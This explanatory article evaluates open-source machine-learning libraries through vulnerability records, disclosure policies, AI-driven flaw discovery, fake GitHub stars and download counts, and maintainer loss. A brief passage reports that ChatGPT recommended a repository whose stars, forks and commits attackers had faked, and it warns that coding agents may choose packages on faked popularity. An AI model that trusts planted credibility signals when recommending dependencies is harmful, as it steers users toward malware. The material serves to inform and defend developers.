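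Most of PyTorch's rise in 2025 came from one day, 25 September, when 12 of its 16 CVEs appeared. Several simply describe wrong results, such as a distance function that returns incorrect values. One of TensorFlow's two CVEs that year, for a function that gives random results, appeared on the same day with a neighbouring number, so the same people may have reported it and the PyTorch CVEs.

The same crash could become a CVE in one project and an ordinary bug report in another, because maintainers differ in what they accept as a security report. PyTorch's *Reporting Security Issues*, the policy shipped with version 1.13.1, was seven lines long and did not itself list any exclusions. The *Security Policy* shipped with version 2.6.0 has 87 lines and excludes several uses, including running untrusted models. The policy for llama.cpp, a program for running language models, is even narrower. Its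 maintainers accept security reports only about listed parts of the code, exclude denial of service in its server, and ask people to report everything else as an ordinary issue.

A project's policy doesn't control every CVE entry, because outside organisations can also issue them. In March 2026, someone proposed a safer way for PyTorch to load one type of model file in a public pull request. ez-lbz (2026) submitted the issue to VulDB, a private vulnerability database, on 7 March as *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize*. It became CVE-2026-4538 on 22 March, before PyTorch's maintainers had responded to the pull request.

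### A disputed flaw and a failed safeguard

CVE-2024-7804 concerns the part of PyTorch that lets computers in a training cluster call functions on one another. According to the report, PyTorch does not check the data it receives, so an attacker could send data that runs code. PyTorch's policy describes this behavior and warns that the distributed features have no access control, send messages unencrypted and are for internal networks only. The advisory's publishers later withdrew it because it "describes known functionality of PyTorch", according to the notice in GitLab's *PyTorch*.

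The withdrawal was reasonable, since the maintainers had documented the behaviour and had nothing to repair. But a team that connects such a cluster to the open internet by mistake is still in danger. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, from the attack-tracking company VulnCheck, reports known exploitation of several kinds of AI product, including platforms that spread work over many computers. A developer who reads only the CVE list could miss this risk, because the warning is in the documentation.

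CVE-2025-32434, by contrast, affected a setting that PyTorch's users had good reason to trust. The person who reported the flaw showed that a model file could run an attacker's commands even with "weights_only=True". OSV's *PyTorch* records the reporter's observation that PyTorch's own documentation described the setting as safe. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, and that version's policy called the setting "secure to our knowledge". CVE-2026-24747, a different flaw in the same setting, followed in January 2026. Lent described any vulnerability there as a real security issue, because "it's supposed to be a safe function".

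Corgea lists both the withdrawn report and CVE-2025-32434 as critical, with a score of 9.8, but only CVE-2025-32434 required PyTorch's maintainers to change anything. A developer has to read the advisories to see the difference, which is practical for a dozen serious entries but not for hundreds.

Related libraries can also undermine a safe default. CraftedSignal describes a 2026 flaw in Stanza, a text-analysis library that fell back on an unsafe method when it loaded PyTorch model files. The flaw involves PyTorch's file format but would not appear in PyTorch's vulnerability count.

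### The surge of 2026

The number of CVEs more than doubled in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. Another reason, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities, is that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers and so record flaws that might previously have gone without one.

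Attacks have not grown as fast as the number of published CVEs. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* identified 495 CVEs that were first known to be exploited in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI, 14 (1.3%) had been exploited.

The 1.4% is not the chance that attackers will use a given CVE, because some of the flaws they first exploit this year were published in earlier years, and some of this year's new flaws will be exploited later. Zero Day Clock does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published, partly because a change in who issues CVE numbers affects only the published count.

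The number of attacks can also rise while the percentage falls. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's security researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, though their count is much narrower than VulnCheck's. The researchers also think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a fix, which reveals the flaw and helps them attack anyone who hasn't updated. The days after a fix appears are therefore more dangerous for users than they used to be.

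Maintainers are struggling to keep up with the flaws AI finds. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to search for flaws. Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source projects directly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 37,966 findings, with only 217 marked as fixed. Poireault (2026) reported the criticism in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

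The comparison is too harsh. The 37,966 are candidates that a model produced, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explains. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic's public ledger listed 5,087 as disclosed, and maintainers are unlikely to fix flaws that nobody has told them about. The fixes amounted to about 4% of the disclosed candidates, rather than 0.6% of all candidates. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, likewise concludes that part of VulnCheck's criticism is valid and part rests on a misreading.

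Maintainers had patched 629 findings by the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is about one in eight of the 5,087 findings, so the backlog is still large. Some of it is reports that maintainers don't accept. VulnCheck notes that curl's developers rejected 19 of 34 published reports, saying they weren't vulnerabilities.

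This makes vulnerability counts from different years hard to compare. If someone uses an AI model to search a library in 2026 and reports 30 flaws, the library may look worse than one that nobody has searched, even if its maintainers fix all 30 within a month and leave its users safer than before the search.

### What to check instead of the count

**Time to fix.** A known flaw is most dangerous between the day it becomes public and the day users install a fix. The dates of the advisory and the first fixed release show how long users waited for one. The time between the private report and the fix is also informative, but maintainers don't always publish it. As with ordinary issues, any average should include flaws that are still open, because leaving them out can make fixes look faster than they are.

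Starting in 2027, maintainers will have less time to fix flaws privately before Anthropic discloses them. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw in the meantime. TensorFlow's policy is to fix most vulnerabilities together in a quarterly release, so under a 30-day deadline, a serious flaw could become public up to two months before the next release unless the maintainers made an exception.

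Many machine-learning projects can't upgrade quickly because of their hardware or other dependencies, so they need security fixes for older versions. In 2022, TensorFlow's maintainers routinely provided these. Many of the November 2022 CVEs list fixes for versions 2.8, 2.9 and 2.10 as well as for the new 2.11. In one case the maintainers left out 2.8 because the fix relied on a newer version of Eigen, a mathematics library.

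The PyTorch advisory for CVE-2026-24747 lists only version 2.10.0 as the fix. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases, based on versions 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, as vulnerable. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) listed its packages as "needs evaluation" the day after the flaw became public. So a team that had to stay on an older version was better served by TensorFlow in 2022, despite its 164 CVEs that year, than by PyTorch in this case. Owners of the older NVIDIA chips that lose ready-made PyTorch packages after version 2.14 should check whether that version will keep receiving security fixes.

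A flaw matters to a project only if an attacker can get harmful input to the faulty code. CraftedSignal describes a flaw in torchvision versions up to 0.28.0 that lets a malicious GIF crash the program or expose nearby memory. A website that passes visitors' GIFs to torchvision needs to fix this immediately, but a laboratory that only analyses images from its own microscope is in little danger. An ordinary scanner sends both the same alert because it compares only library names and versions. Some scanners also try to trace whether the project calls the faulty function, though compiled code makes this harder.

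The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. According to RadicalNotion.AI's *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities*, none of TensorFlow's 432 CVEs are in it, although 260 have public exploit code. Much of that code may be short examples that make a function crash, since TensorFlow's advisories often include one. The absence of known attacks is reassuring, but it doesn't prove there were none, because companies may not notice or report an attack on an internal training server.

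*On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (Kancharoendee, Phichitphanphong et al., 2025) examined 679 projects behind PyPI packages, all with at least one published advisory. Only 303 had a security policy, and nearly all of those policies offered a private way to report flaws, most often by email.

People still opened 787 security-related issues in public after their project had set up a private channel. The researchers found these issues by their labels, so not all of them are vulnerabilities; one, for example, is a request for a feature giving users several access tokens. A policy doesn't prove that anyone reads the reports. A series of past advisories that thank outside reporters and appeared together with a fix is better evidence.

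### Two invented libraries compared

Suppose a team building a service that analyses images from the public has to choose between two invented libraries, Alder and Birch. All the numbers are also invented and cover the past two years.

| Measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs | 48 | 4 |
| CVEs reachable in the team's service | 5 | 2 |
| Average days from publication to a fixed release | 3 | 120 |
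| Flaws also fixed in the previous version | 44 | 0 |
| Flaws with known exploitation | 0 | 1 |
| Private reporting channel | Yes, usually answers within a week | None |

Alder has 12 times as many CVEs. To compare the actual exposure, the team can multiply the number of reachable flaws by the days that each one stays open to attack. This includes the team's own delay in installing a fix, which is usually 7 days:

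Alder: 5 × (3 + 7) = 50 flaw-days

Birch: 2 × (120 + 7) = 254 flaw-days

Birch leaves the team exposed for about five times as long, and attackers have already exploited one of its flaws. It probably has more flaws that nobody has reported, since it offers no safe way to report them.

The result depends on how quickly the team updates. If it takes u days to install a fix, the two libraries are equal when:

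5 × (3 + u) = 2 × (120 + u)

15 + 5u = 240 + 2u

u = 75

A team that takes longer than 75 days to install fixes would be more exposed with Alder, because it would leave more published flaws open and gain little from the maintainers' speed. A high count is a drawback for a team that seldom updates. Alder's fixes for its previous version reduce the problem, since installing them is less likely to break existing code. With Alder, the team will also get 43 alerts about flaws that its service can't reach, and somebody has to check each one before dismissing it.

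The calculation covers only published flaws and treats them all as equally serious. One reachable flaw that attackers already use should outweigh dozens that only crash a function. But the team can find most of the figures for the calculation in advisories and release dates, and the work takes an afternoon for a library with few reachable flaws.

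## Can stars and download counts be trusted?

Popular libraries attract more people looking for flaws, which partly explains their long vulnerability lists. Developers also treat popularity itself as a good sign, usually judging it by GitHub stars and downloads. Both counts are only loosely related to actual use, and anyone can inflate them cheaply. But most repositories with bought stars seem to spread malware, and few belong to libraries that people install. A developer choosing between established machine-learning libraries is therefore more likely to misinterpret a genuine count than to encounter a fake one.

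### What each number records

GitHub's *Watcher API Changes* described starring as "basically a way to bookmark interesting repositories". Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, list other motives, such as recommending a project to one's followers or supporting its maintainer. None of these requires installing the library. People seldom remove stars, so the total includes interest from many years ago.

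A fork is a personal copy of a repository on GitHub. Outside contributors usually make one before they propose a change, but many people make a copy and never change it.

A download is one transfer of a package from a registry such as PyPI. For each download, PyPI logs the package's name and version, the time, and the program used. Many downloads come from automated builds. A team that tests its code on a fresh machine after every commit may download the same library hundreds of times a day. Other downloads come from mirrors, which are servers that copy the whole registry.

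Download counts can also be too low. A company that keeps its own copy of a package may download it once for a thousand employees, and PyPI does not count PyTorch downloads from the project's own site. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy et al., 2025) points out that a widely deployed project may have few recent downloads.

A dependent is another package or repository that lists the library as a dependency. Of these numbers, the dependent count is the best evidence of use, because somebody wrote code that needs the library. The count leaves out private code, so a library that researchers mostly use in their own experiments may have few dependents. An owner could also inflate the count by publishing small packages that depend on the library, so it helps to check who owns the dependents.

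### How closely stars and downloads follow use

*The Fault in Our Stars* (Koch, Klein and Johns, 2024) compared stars with downloads for packages in three programming languages. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1, the correlation was 0.47 for PHP, 0.33 for Ruby and 0.14 for JavaScript. In PHP and Ruby, more than a fifth of packages had many downloads but few stars. The researchers think these are mostly small utilities that are installed as dependencies of other software, so the people who use them hardly notice them.

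To measure actual use, researchers looked for 58 JavaScript libraries on the front pages of the 100,000 most popular websites, about 71% of which loaded. The number of websites using a library correlated at 0.61 with its stars and 0.63 with its downloads. Stars and downloads are therefore moderately good guides to use, but they can be very misleading about a single library. Backbone, a framework for web applications, had 28,056 stars and appeared on 993 sites. jQuery Migrate, which keeps old code working with newer versions of the jQuery library, had 1,966 stars and appeared on 9,775 sites.

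The study did not cover Python, and nobody can repeat its website test for machine-learning libraries because most of them run on private machines. The reasons for the weak correlations probably apply here too, since people also star machine-learning projects without installing them and don't star every dependency they install.

A package's star count may come from the wrong repository. The npm package for Highcharts, a charting library, linked to a repository with 203 stars, while the main repository had 11,683. A Ruby package with only 1,953 downloads linked to the repository of React, a web framework with over 216,000 stars. An attacker can link a malicious package to any famous repository, so a developer should check that the repository lists the package as its own.

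### How researchers detect fake stars

Sellers openly advertise GitHub stars, with prices starting at about $0.10 each in 2024. According to Swierzy et al., GitHub detects and removes the cheapest stars within a month, while "quality" stars from more convincing accounts cost about ten times as much.

In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (2024), He, Kapravelos and colleagues searched for fake stars among the 326 million in public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024. Their tool, StarScout, looks for two patterns that sellers of fake stars find hard to avoid.

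The low-activity rule flags accounts that starred one repository, took at most one other action there on the same day, and did nothing else. The lockstep rule flags groups of accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories at about the same time. Sellers who promise fast delivery to many customers tend to produce this pattern because they reuse accounts.

In this invented example, a lockstep group needs at least three accounts and three repositories. Each repository must have stars from at least two of the accounts within 30 days.

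| Account | Starred X | Starred Y | Starred Z | Other activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 March | 10 May | – | Stars only |
| B | 5 March | – | 1 August | Stars only |
| C | – | 12 May | 3 August | Stars only |
| D | 4 March | – | – | None |
| E | 20 October | 15 January | – | Regular commits |

Accounts A, B and C form a lockstep group, although none of them starred all three repositories. A and B starred X three days apart, A and C starred Y two days apart, and B and C starred Z two days apart. D matches the low-activity rule. E starred two of the same repositories, but months before or after the others, so neither rule applies.

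StarScout's lockstep rule requires at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, and each repository must have stars from at least 25 of those accounts within 30 days.

A GitHub account that has starred one project and done little else could be a throwaway that belongs to a seller, or it could belong to a person who joined and lost interest. StarScout, a tool that detects fake stars, therefore ignores stars from such accounts unless a repository has at least 50 of them. Its developers chose 50 because sellers often set that as the minimum order. They didn't thoroughly test other cutoffs, and this one would miss a library with 40 bought stars.

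A repository can have fake stars that its owner never bought, because star sellers' accounts also star famous projects to look normal. A repository counted as having run a campaign only if fake stars made up more than 10% of its total stars and, in at least one month, it received more than 50 fake stars and they made up over half of its new stars.

The two rules flagged 6.0 million stars, about 1.8% of the stars in the data. The stricter test left 18,617 repositories with suspected campaigns, which accounted for 3.81 million of the flagged stars. Suspected campaigns surged in 2024. In July of that year, one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars had one.

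### How reliable the detection is

To estimate how much StarScout misses, He and colleagues tested it on a malware operation that other investigators had already exposed. StarScout found 688 of the operation's 847 repositories (81%) and 76% of its 15,672 accounts. It may do worse on a legitimate company that buys a few hundred stars carefully, since the test included only malware.

False positives are harder to measure, because outsiders can't prove that someone bought a star. The researchers used deletions as indirect evidence. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories with suspected campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 4%. Without the stricter test, only 14% of the repositories flagged by the low-activity rule had disappeared, so the rule is unreliable on its own.

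The deletions are good evidence that most of the flagged repositories were malicious or broke GitHub's rules. They are much weaker evidence about the 1,783 still online, which would include any real libraries. The researchers note that even if StarScout were right about 99% of repositories, it would wrongly flag about 180. If all of those were still online, they would make up a tenth of the remaining repositories. A StarScout warning about an established library is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that the owner cheated.

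### Which repositories had fake stars

Most of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or video game cheats. The researchers infer that the repositories were probably disguised malware.

They also read 580 of the surviving repositories and found spam or phishing in 131. AI and large language models were the most common legitimate subject, with 96 repositories, followed by blockchain with 76. Many of the AI repositories held code for academic papers or startup products. Startups have a reason to buy stars even if no developer is fooled, because some investors treat stars as a sign of a promising product. The researchers didn't compare these figures with AI's share of popular repositories in general, so the figures don't show that AI projects buy stars more often than others.

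Few of the suspected repositories contained a library that a developer would install. Packages in registries linked to only 229 of the 18,617. Those 229 accounted for 738 packages, 159 of them on PyPI, and about 70% of the packages had no other package depending on them. The true number is somewhat higher, because many packages don't name their repository. Still, when the security company Socket began to warn customers about dependencies with suspected campaigns, only 283 of two million software inventories triggered a warning.

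### Do fake stars attract real users?

He and colleagues also examined whether fake stars attract real ones. They modeled a repository's real stars each month using its real and fake stars from earlier months, allowing for lasting differences between repositories. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, but the association was slightly negative from then on. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the next month and 0.15% more the month after, and the association stayed positive.

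Any promotional effect therefore lasted less than two months, and even this may be an overestimate. If a seller delivers part of an order from accounts that StarScout misses, the model will count those stars as real ones that the detected fakes attracted. The later decline doesn't prove that buying stars backfires, since owners who buy them may also neglect their software.

Shen and colleagues avoided these problems with an experiment. They randomly chose 100 of 622 packages newly listed on PyPI to receive stars from people they knew. They also bought 50 stars each for 25 of these packages. The median gain was 69 stars for those 25 packages and 20 for the other 75. Over the following months, neither group had detectably more downloads, forks, issues or pull requests than the packages the researchers had left alone.

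In a second experiment, the researchers used a script to raise the median downloads of randomly chosen packages from about 20 to 100. Four months later, they found no effect on new downloads or repository activity. But the experiment shows how easily anyone can inflate downloads. The script's downloads counted as human even though the researchers excluded known mirrors and other bots from their figures.

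A new package with 70 stars still looks obscure, so the results don't show what would happen if an owner bought 5,000 stars. They also predate the routine use of coding agents. Shen and colleagues suggest that fake popularity may be more dangerous when a coding agent picks the package and nobody checks it closely.

### Newer evidence from 2025 and 2026

The most relevant newer measurement for machine learning covers 15 frameworks for building AI agents. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, looked for three warning signs: an account no more than a week old when it gave the star, an empty profile, and an hour in which the repository received at least 50 stars. They flagged any star with two or more of these. In 12 of the frameworks, fewer than 5% of stars were flagged. These are the other three, with shares calculated from the study's counts:

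| | Langflow | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total stars | 146,655 | 182,405 | 19,699 |
| Flagged stars | 27.7% | 16.8% | 5.9% |
| From accounts up to a week old | 27.2% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| From accounts with empty profiles | 56.1% | 27.6% | 25.3% |
| In hours with at least 50 stars | 1.9% | 60.7% | 23.5% |
| Code contributors per 1,000 stars | 4.8 | 9.4 | 22.2 |

AutoGPT's 16.8% looks alarming but is about what coincidence would produce. If people with empty profiles were no more common in busy hours than at other times, the share of stars with both signs would be:

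27.6% × 60.7% ≈ 16.8%

The same calculation for OpenAI's framework gives 5.9%, which equals the flagged share. Both patterns are consistent with many ordinary people arriving at once. AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in April 2023, when demonstrations of it spread on social media.

Langflow is harder to explain this way, because over a quarter of its stars came from accounts at most a week old. Zhang and colleagues suggest that news of IBM's plan to buy Langflow's parent company may have drawn attention to it, and they do not conclude that anyone faked the stars. Even if someone did, the data can't show who was responsible.

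The number of contributors per 1,000 stars is harder to fake than the star count itself. LangChain, for example, had 41. But a burst of publicity lowers the ratio even if the library is as good as before, so the ratio works better for comparing projects with similar histories.

Outsiders can no longer check who starred a repository as easily as these researchers did. GitHub limited the public lists of who starred a repository to its administrators and collaborators because spammers had been collecting people's details from them (*Upcoming access restrictions to public API endpoints and UI views*, 2026). The public activity feed that StarScout relied on has also missed most stars since mid-2025, according to ClickHouse's *Everything You Always Wanted To Know About GitHub*. gitwal's independent *GitHub activity archive* still records who gave each star, but it covers only 43% of hours. A count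 like StarScout's for 2025 or 2026 would therefore miss many stars.

Developers can still see when a repository gained its stars. In September 2026 GitHub introduced a service that gives star counts over time without names (*New API endpoint provides privacy-safe star history data*, 2026). Tianzhou explains in *The New GitHub Star History API* that it covers every public repository and gives a figure for each day. A sudden jump is suspicious if no release, news story or viral post explains it.

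On 30 November 2026, attackers still had nine repositories posing as installers for AI tools, including Langflow, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1. InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* lists the warning signs: a brand-new account, hundreds of stars but no watchers (people who follow a repository's updates), no releases, and a download hosted outside GitHub.

Some attackers fake several signals together. *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery* (Neely, Island, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Island investigated, in which 88 repositories had fake stars, forks and commit histories. When Island's researchers asked ChatGPT for the best tools for a certain job, one of these repositories was among its top recommendations. Island could not tell which signal, if any, had caused this. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026) explains that attackers can also use GitHub's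 automation to repeatedly make trivial changes to a file, so that a repository always looks recently updated. When stars, forks and recent commits all make a repository look trustworthy, one attacker may therefore have faked all three.

### What badges can add

Developers in the npm survey ranked badges last, but some badges do reflect a package's quality.

*Adding sparkle to social coding* (Trockman and colleagues, 2018), a large study of npm badges, found that badges based on a real measurement, such as test results, test coverage or the age of dependencies, were mostly reliable. Packages that displayed them tended to have more tests and more up-to-date dependencies, though the benefits did not always last. As with provenance records, the badges probably reflect good habits the maintainers already had.

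A badge that only links to a chat room or names the licence is little evidence of quality. Any badge can mislead, because it is just an image and an owner can display one that always reads "passing". Clicking a test badge should lead to the test results. For a machine-learning library, the developer should also check which hardware the tests ran on, since a library can pass every test on an ordinary processor and still fail on a GPU.

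### Do more users make a library safer?

There is a good argument that they do. Suppose each user has a one in 100,000 chance of running into a certain bug and reporting it in a given month. The chance that at least one of N users reports it that month is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ᴺ

If each user independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of encountering a bug, the chance that at least one of 1,000 users encounters it is about 1%. With a million users, it is over 99.99%. A popular library's users should therefore find its common bugs quickly, and new users benefit from their reports.

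But N includes only people who could run into the bug. If it affects one old graphics card, N is the number of people who use the library with that card, which may be tiny even for PyTorch. Silent errors also go unreported because users don't notice them, and ordinary use seldom triggers a security flaw that needs a deliberately malformed input. The fuzzer Orion, for example, found dozens of new vulnerabilities in TensorFlow and PyTorch despite their many users.

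The long vulnerability lists of popular libraries don't prove the argument, because these libraries may have more code and therefore more flaws. To settle the question, researchers would need to search equally hard for flaws in popular and obscure libraries of similar size and compare the flaws that remained. None of the studies cited here did this.

The other argument is that a popular library is more likely to find new maintainers if the old ones leave. The lifespan study by He, Ye and Zhou partly supports this. They trained a model on about 103,000 repositories, half of them deprecated, and tested how often it could tell which of two repositories would last longer. With measures of activity such as commits and issues, it was right about 72% of the time. Adding new stars raised this to 75%. Adding centrality, which gives more weight to stars from users who have also starred other important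 repositories, raised it to 81%.

Popularity helps to predict survival even when the model already accounts for how active a project is. However, centrality favours older repositories, which have already proved they can last. The model had no separate measure of age, so some of the improvement in prediction may come from age. The study also didn't examine whether popular projects survived because new people took over.

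Direct evidence of such rescues is less encouraging, since *Beyond the Grave* found that new contributors prompted fewer than one in ten of the revivals it studied. CNTK and Chainer were well known but were not rescued either. Adobe's code editor Brackets kept gaining stars at a steady rate while its development slowed from 2015, and its stars surged in 2021, the year it was discontinued. Its centrality had been falling since 2015, so the kind of user who starred it was more informative than the number of stars.

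A library's popularity helps developers most when they use the library as most other people do, on common hardware and with its best-known functions. A team that needs an unusual feature of a popular library may be relying on code that hardly anyone else runs.

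## How much does it matter who maintains a library?

A library can have a million users and still depend on one or two people who know how it works. Those people may be volunteers, employees of a company that needs the library, or members of a project hosted by a non-profit foundation. Developers often trust a library more if it has a well-known backer. Projects with some kinds of backing do tend to last slightly longer, but companies and foundations also end projects. MXNet and TorchServe, two machine-learning projects with prominent backers, ended without a period of continued security fixes.

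### How many people would have to leave?

The truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project without anyone who knows most of its code. The name comes from imagining that a truck hits them. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) estimated it from commit histories. A program scores how well each developer knows each file. Creating or changing a file often raises a developer's score, and changes by other people lower it. The developer with the highest score is the file's main author. The truck factor is the size of the smallest group of main authors who together account for at least half the files.

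Here is an invented library with ten files:

| Developer | Part of the library | Files as main author | Last commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Model layers | 4 | March 2025 |
| Ben | GPU operations | 3 | June 2025 |
| Chloe | Data loading | 2 | November 2026 |
| Dev | Documentation tools | 1 | October 2026 |

Ana is the main author of 40% of the files, which is less than half. Ana and Ben together account for 70%, so the truck factor is 2.

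Avelino and colleagues count a developer as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent commit. By that rule, Ana and Ben have both left, and the library has lost all its core developers. Someone who checked only the date of the last commit would see that the library changed this autumn.

The truck factor also doesn't show which knowledge is missing. If only Ben had left, the library would still have a core developer, but nobody who knew the GPU code. And the method relies on people understanding the code they commit, which is less certain when a coding agent wrote it.

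### What happens when the core developers leave?

Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 1,932 popular GitHub projects in six programming languages. The truck factor was 1 in 57% of them and 2 in another 25%. All the core developers had left at least once in 315 projects (16%), and 128 of those (41%) had recovered by gaining at least one new core developer. In 86% of the recoveries, the project gained exactly one, so most of the recovered projects were about as fragile as before.

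A higher truck factor helps but doesn't fully protect a library. All six core developers of the Point Cloud Library, which processes 3D scans, had stopped working on it by June 2015. A non-profit organisation had supported the library, but it stopped updating its website and social media accounts in 2014.

The researchers also heard from 33 people who had taken over a project. The most common motive, which 17 mentioned, was that they used the software themselves. Five had struggled to get access to the main repository, in some cases because the old maintainers had disappeared. On PyPI, a new maintainer also needs the right to publish under the package's name, so it is worth checking whether more than one person can make a release.

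*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study on 36,464 projects, most of them smaller, and found much worse outcomes. About 90% had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27% of those had recovered. Around 70% of the projects that suffered such a loss did so within their first three years.

Small projects probably do lose their developers more often, but the definitions also differ. If a library's only developer stops and nobody else makes a commit, the developer's last commit is also the project's last, so under Avelino and colleagues' rule the developer never counts as gone. Their 16% therefore leaves out the simplest kind of abandonment. Nourry and colleagues checked year by year whether each core developer had been inactive for at least a year, which seems to include this case.

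But the 90% probably includes finished projects and long breaks. In the first study's data, 18% of core developers had returned after more than a year without a commit.

The two studies also differ on which projects recover. In the first, the survivors were younger and had fewer developers when the loss occurred, while in the second they were older and had more contributors. So neither age nor size reliably predicts whether someone will step in.

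### Does a contributor's reputation help?

Some developers look at who wrote the code as well as how many people did. In *Trusting code in the wild*, Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) tested whether a person's place in a network of collaborators could be used as a proxy for reputation. They studied 1,644 Rust packages, made up of the most downloaded ones and their dependencies. They linked two developers if both had changed the same file within 30 days or if one had reviewed the other's code. The resulting network had 6,949 people.

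One of their measures is closeness, which in its simplest form is 1 divided by the average number of steps from a developer to everyone else. A developer who averages two steps from the others scores 0.5, and one who averages four steps scores 0.25.

The researchers then surveyed 285 of the developers, and 51% said that contributors' reputations always or often affected how carefully they reviewed a dependency. Only 24% always or often reviewed the code at all before adding or updating a package, and many explained that there was too much of it to review.

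Each respondent also saw ten names from the network and said how closely they would check changes from each person. People with higher closeness scores got less scrutiny, but the effect was small. The network measures explained 2% of the variation in the answers overall, and 6% among respondents whose answers differed between people. Most respondents (148 of the 241 who answered fully) gave the same answer for all ten names. Some appeared to be thinking of changes to their own projects, and said they would check everyone's work because anyone can make a mistake.

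The network was also a poor guide to who knew whom. When it linked a respondent to one of the ten people, the respondent remembered working with that person in only 18% of cases and had never heard of them in 41%.

Hamer and colleagues recommend that GitHub and the package registries give well-connected contributors a badge. They argue that collaboration is harder to fake than a follower count. But their study measured how much checking developers would do, not whether code from well-connected contributors has fewer flaws. A badge that encourages people to check less would also make accounts with it more valuable to steal.

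### When one company does most of the work

A company can pay several people to maintain a library, which helps protect users if one of them leaves. One person who had taken over a project told Avelino and colleagues that it had never been at risk, because a company backed it. But a company can move all its developers to other work on the same day.

The two main deep-learning frameworks have each depended heavily on one company. Excluding commits by volunteers, Meta made 84% of PyTorch's commits and Google made 85% of TensorFlow's, according to *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024). Either framework could easily survive losing one or two people, but if the truck factor counted companies instead of people, it would probably be 1 for both.

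A company's involvement can affect a project's decisions as well as its staffing. *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (2024) describes companies that contributed code and developers but also used their resources to control a project, which made it less open to others. A famous owner doesn't keep attackers out either, and a later section describes a Microsoft package that was hijacked.

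Companies that support open-source projects sometimes leave. Németh and Wachs (2025), in *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, cite research on OpenStack, a system for running cloud computing, in which more than half of the companies that joined for one version later withdrew. Their own study covers Mozilla, which had developed the Rust programming language and laid off many of the people working on it in August 2020. The researchers used the earlier growth of Rust's open-source libraries to project later growth, then compared the projection with what happened.

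Weekly commits to the libraries immediately fell by 9%. Mozilla's developers had made only about 1% of the commits earlier that year, so most of the drop came from other developers. After 20 weeks, the numbers of new developers and new projects were each more than 20% below the projection, but the numbers of departing developers and abandoned projects had not changed significantly.

Mozilla's exit therefore did little immediate harm to teams that already used a Rust library. The longer-term danger was that too few new people would join to replace those who eventually left. The study covers a single event and has no comparison group, so other changes in late 2020 may explain part of the drop. It also covers libraries built around Rust, most of which Mozilla didn't write. If Meta withdrew from PyTorch, the framework would lose the people who have made most of its commits, so the harm would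 be much more direct.

### How four machine-learning projects ended

CNTK belonged to Microsoft, and Chainer belonged to the Japanese company Preferred Networks. In 2019 Microsoft described version 2.7 as CNTK's last main release and said it would consider later bug fixes case by case. That December, Preferred Networks announced that it was moving its own research to PyTorch and that Chainer would get only bug fixes and maintenance. Users of both frameworks therefore had clear warning and at least some prospect of bug fixes.

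The Apache Software Foundation backed MXNet, a deep-learning framework. According to the foundation's *Apache MXNet*, it became a top-level project, a status that Apache gives to established projects, in September 2022 and retired in September 2023. Its GitHub repository became read-only on 17 November 2023, according to the foundation's *Apache MXNet for Deep Learning*, and after that nobody could add a security fix there. Apache still offers the old releases and source code for download, and anyone may continue the work elsewhere, but a company that runs MXNet would have to fix any new flaw itself.

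The end of a framework also affects the tools around it. According to NVIDIA's *MXNet* page, version 1.39 of DALI, a library for loading and preparing training data, is the last to support MXNet. A team that uses DALI with MXNet must therefore stay on version 1.39 or earlier.

TorchServe runs PyTorch models as a service that other programs can call over a network. It ended while its parent project, PyTorch, was thriving. The notice in PyTorch's *TorchServe* documentation is headed "Limited Maintenance", but it rules out any planned updates, bug fixes or security patches. The notice was up by 3 March 2025, when a user asked the reason for it (ily666666 (2025), in *Why is TorchServe No Longer Actively Maintained?*). TorchServe's repository became read-only on 7 August.

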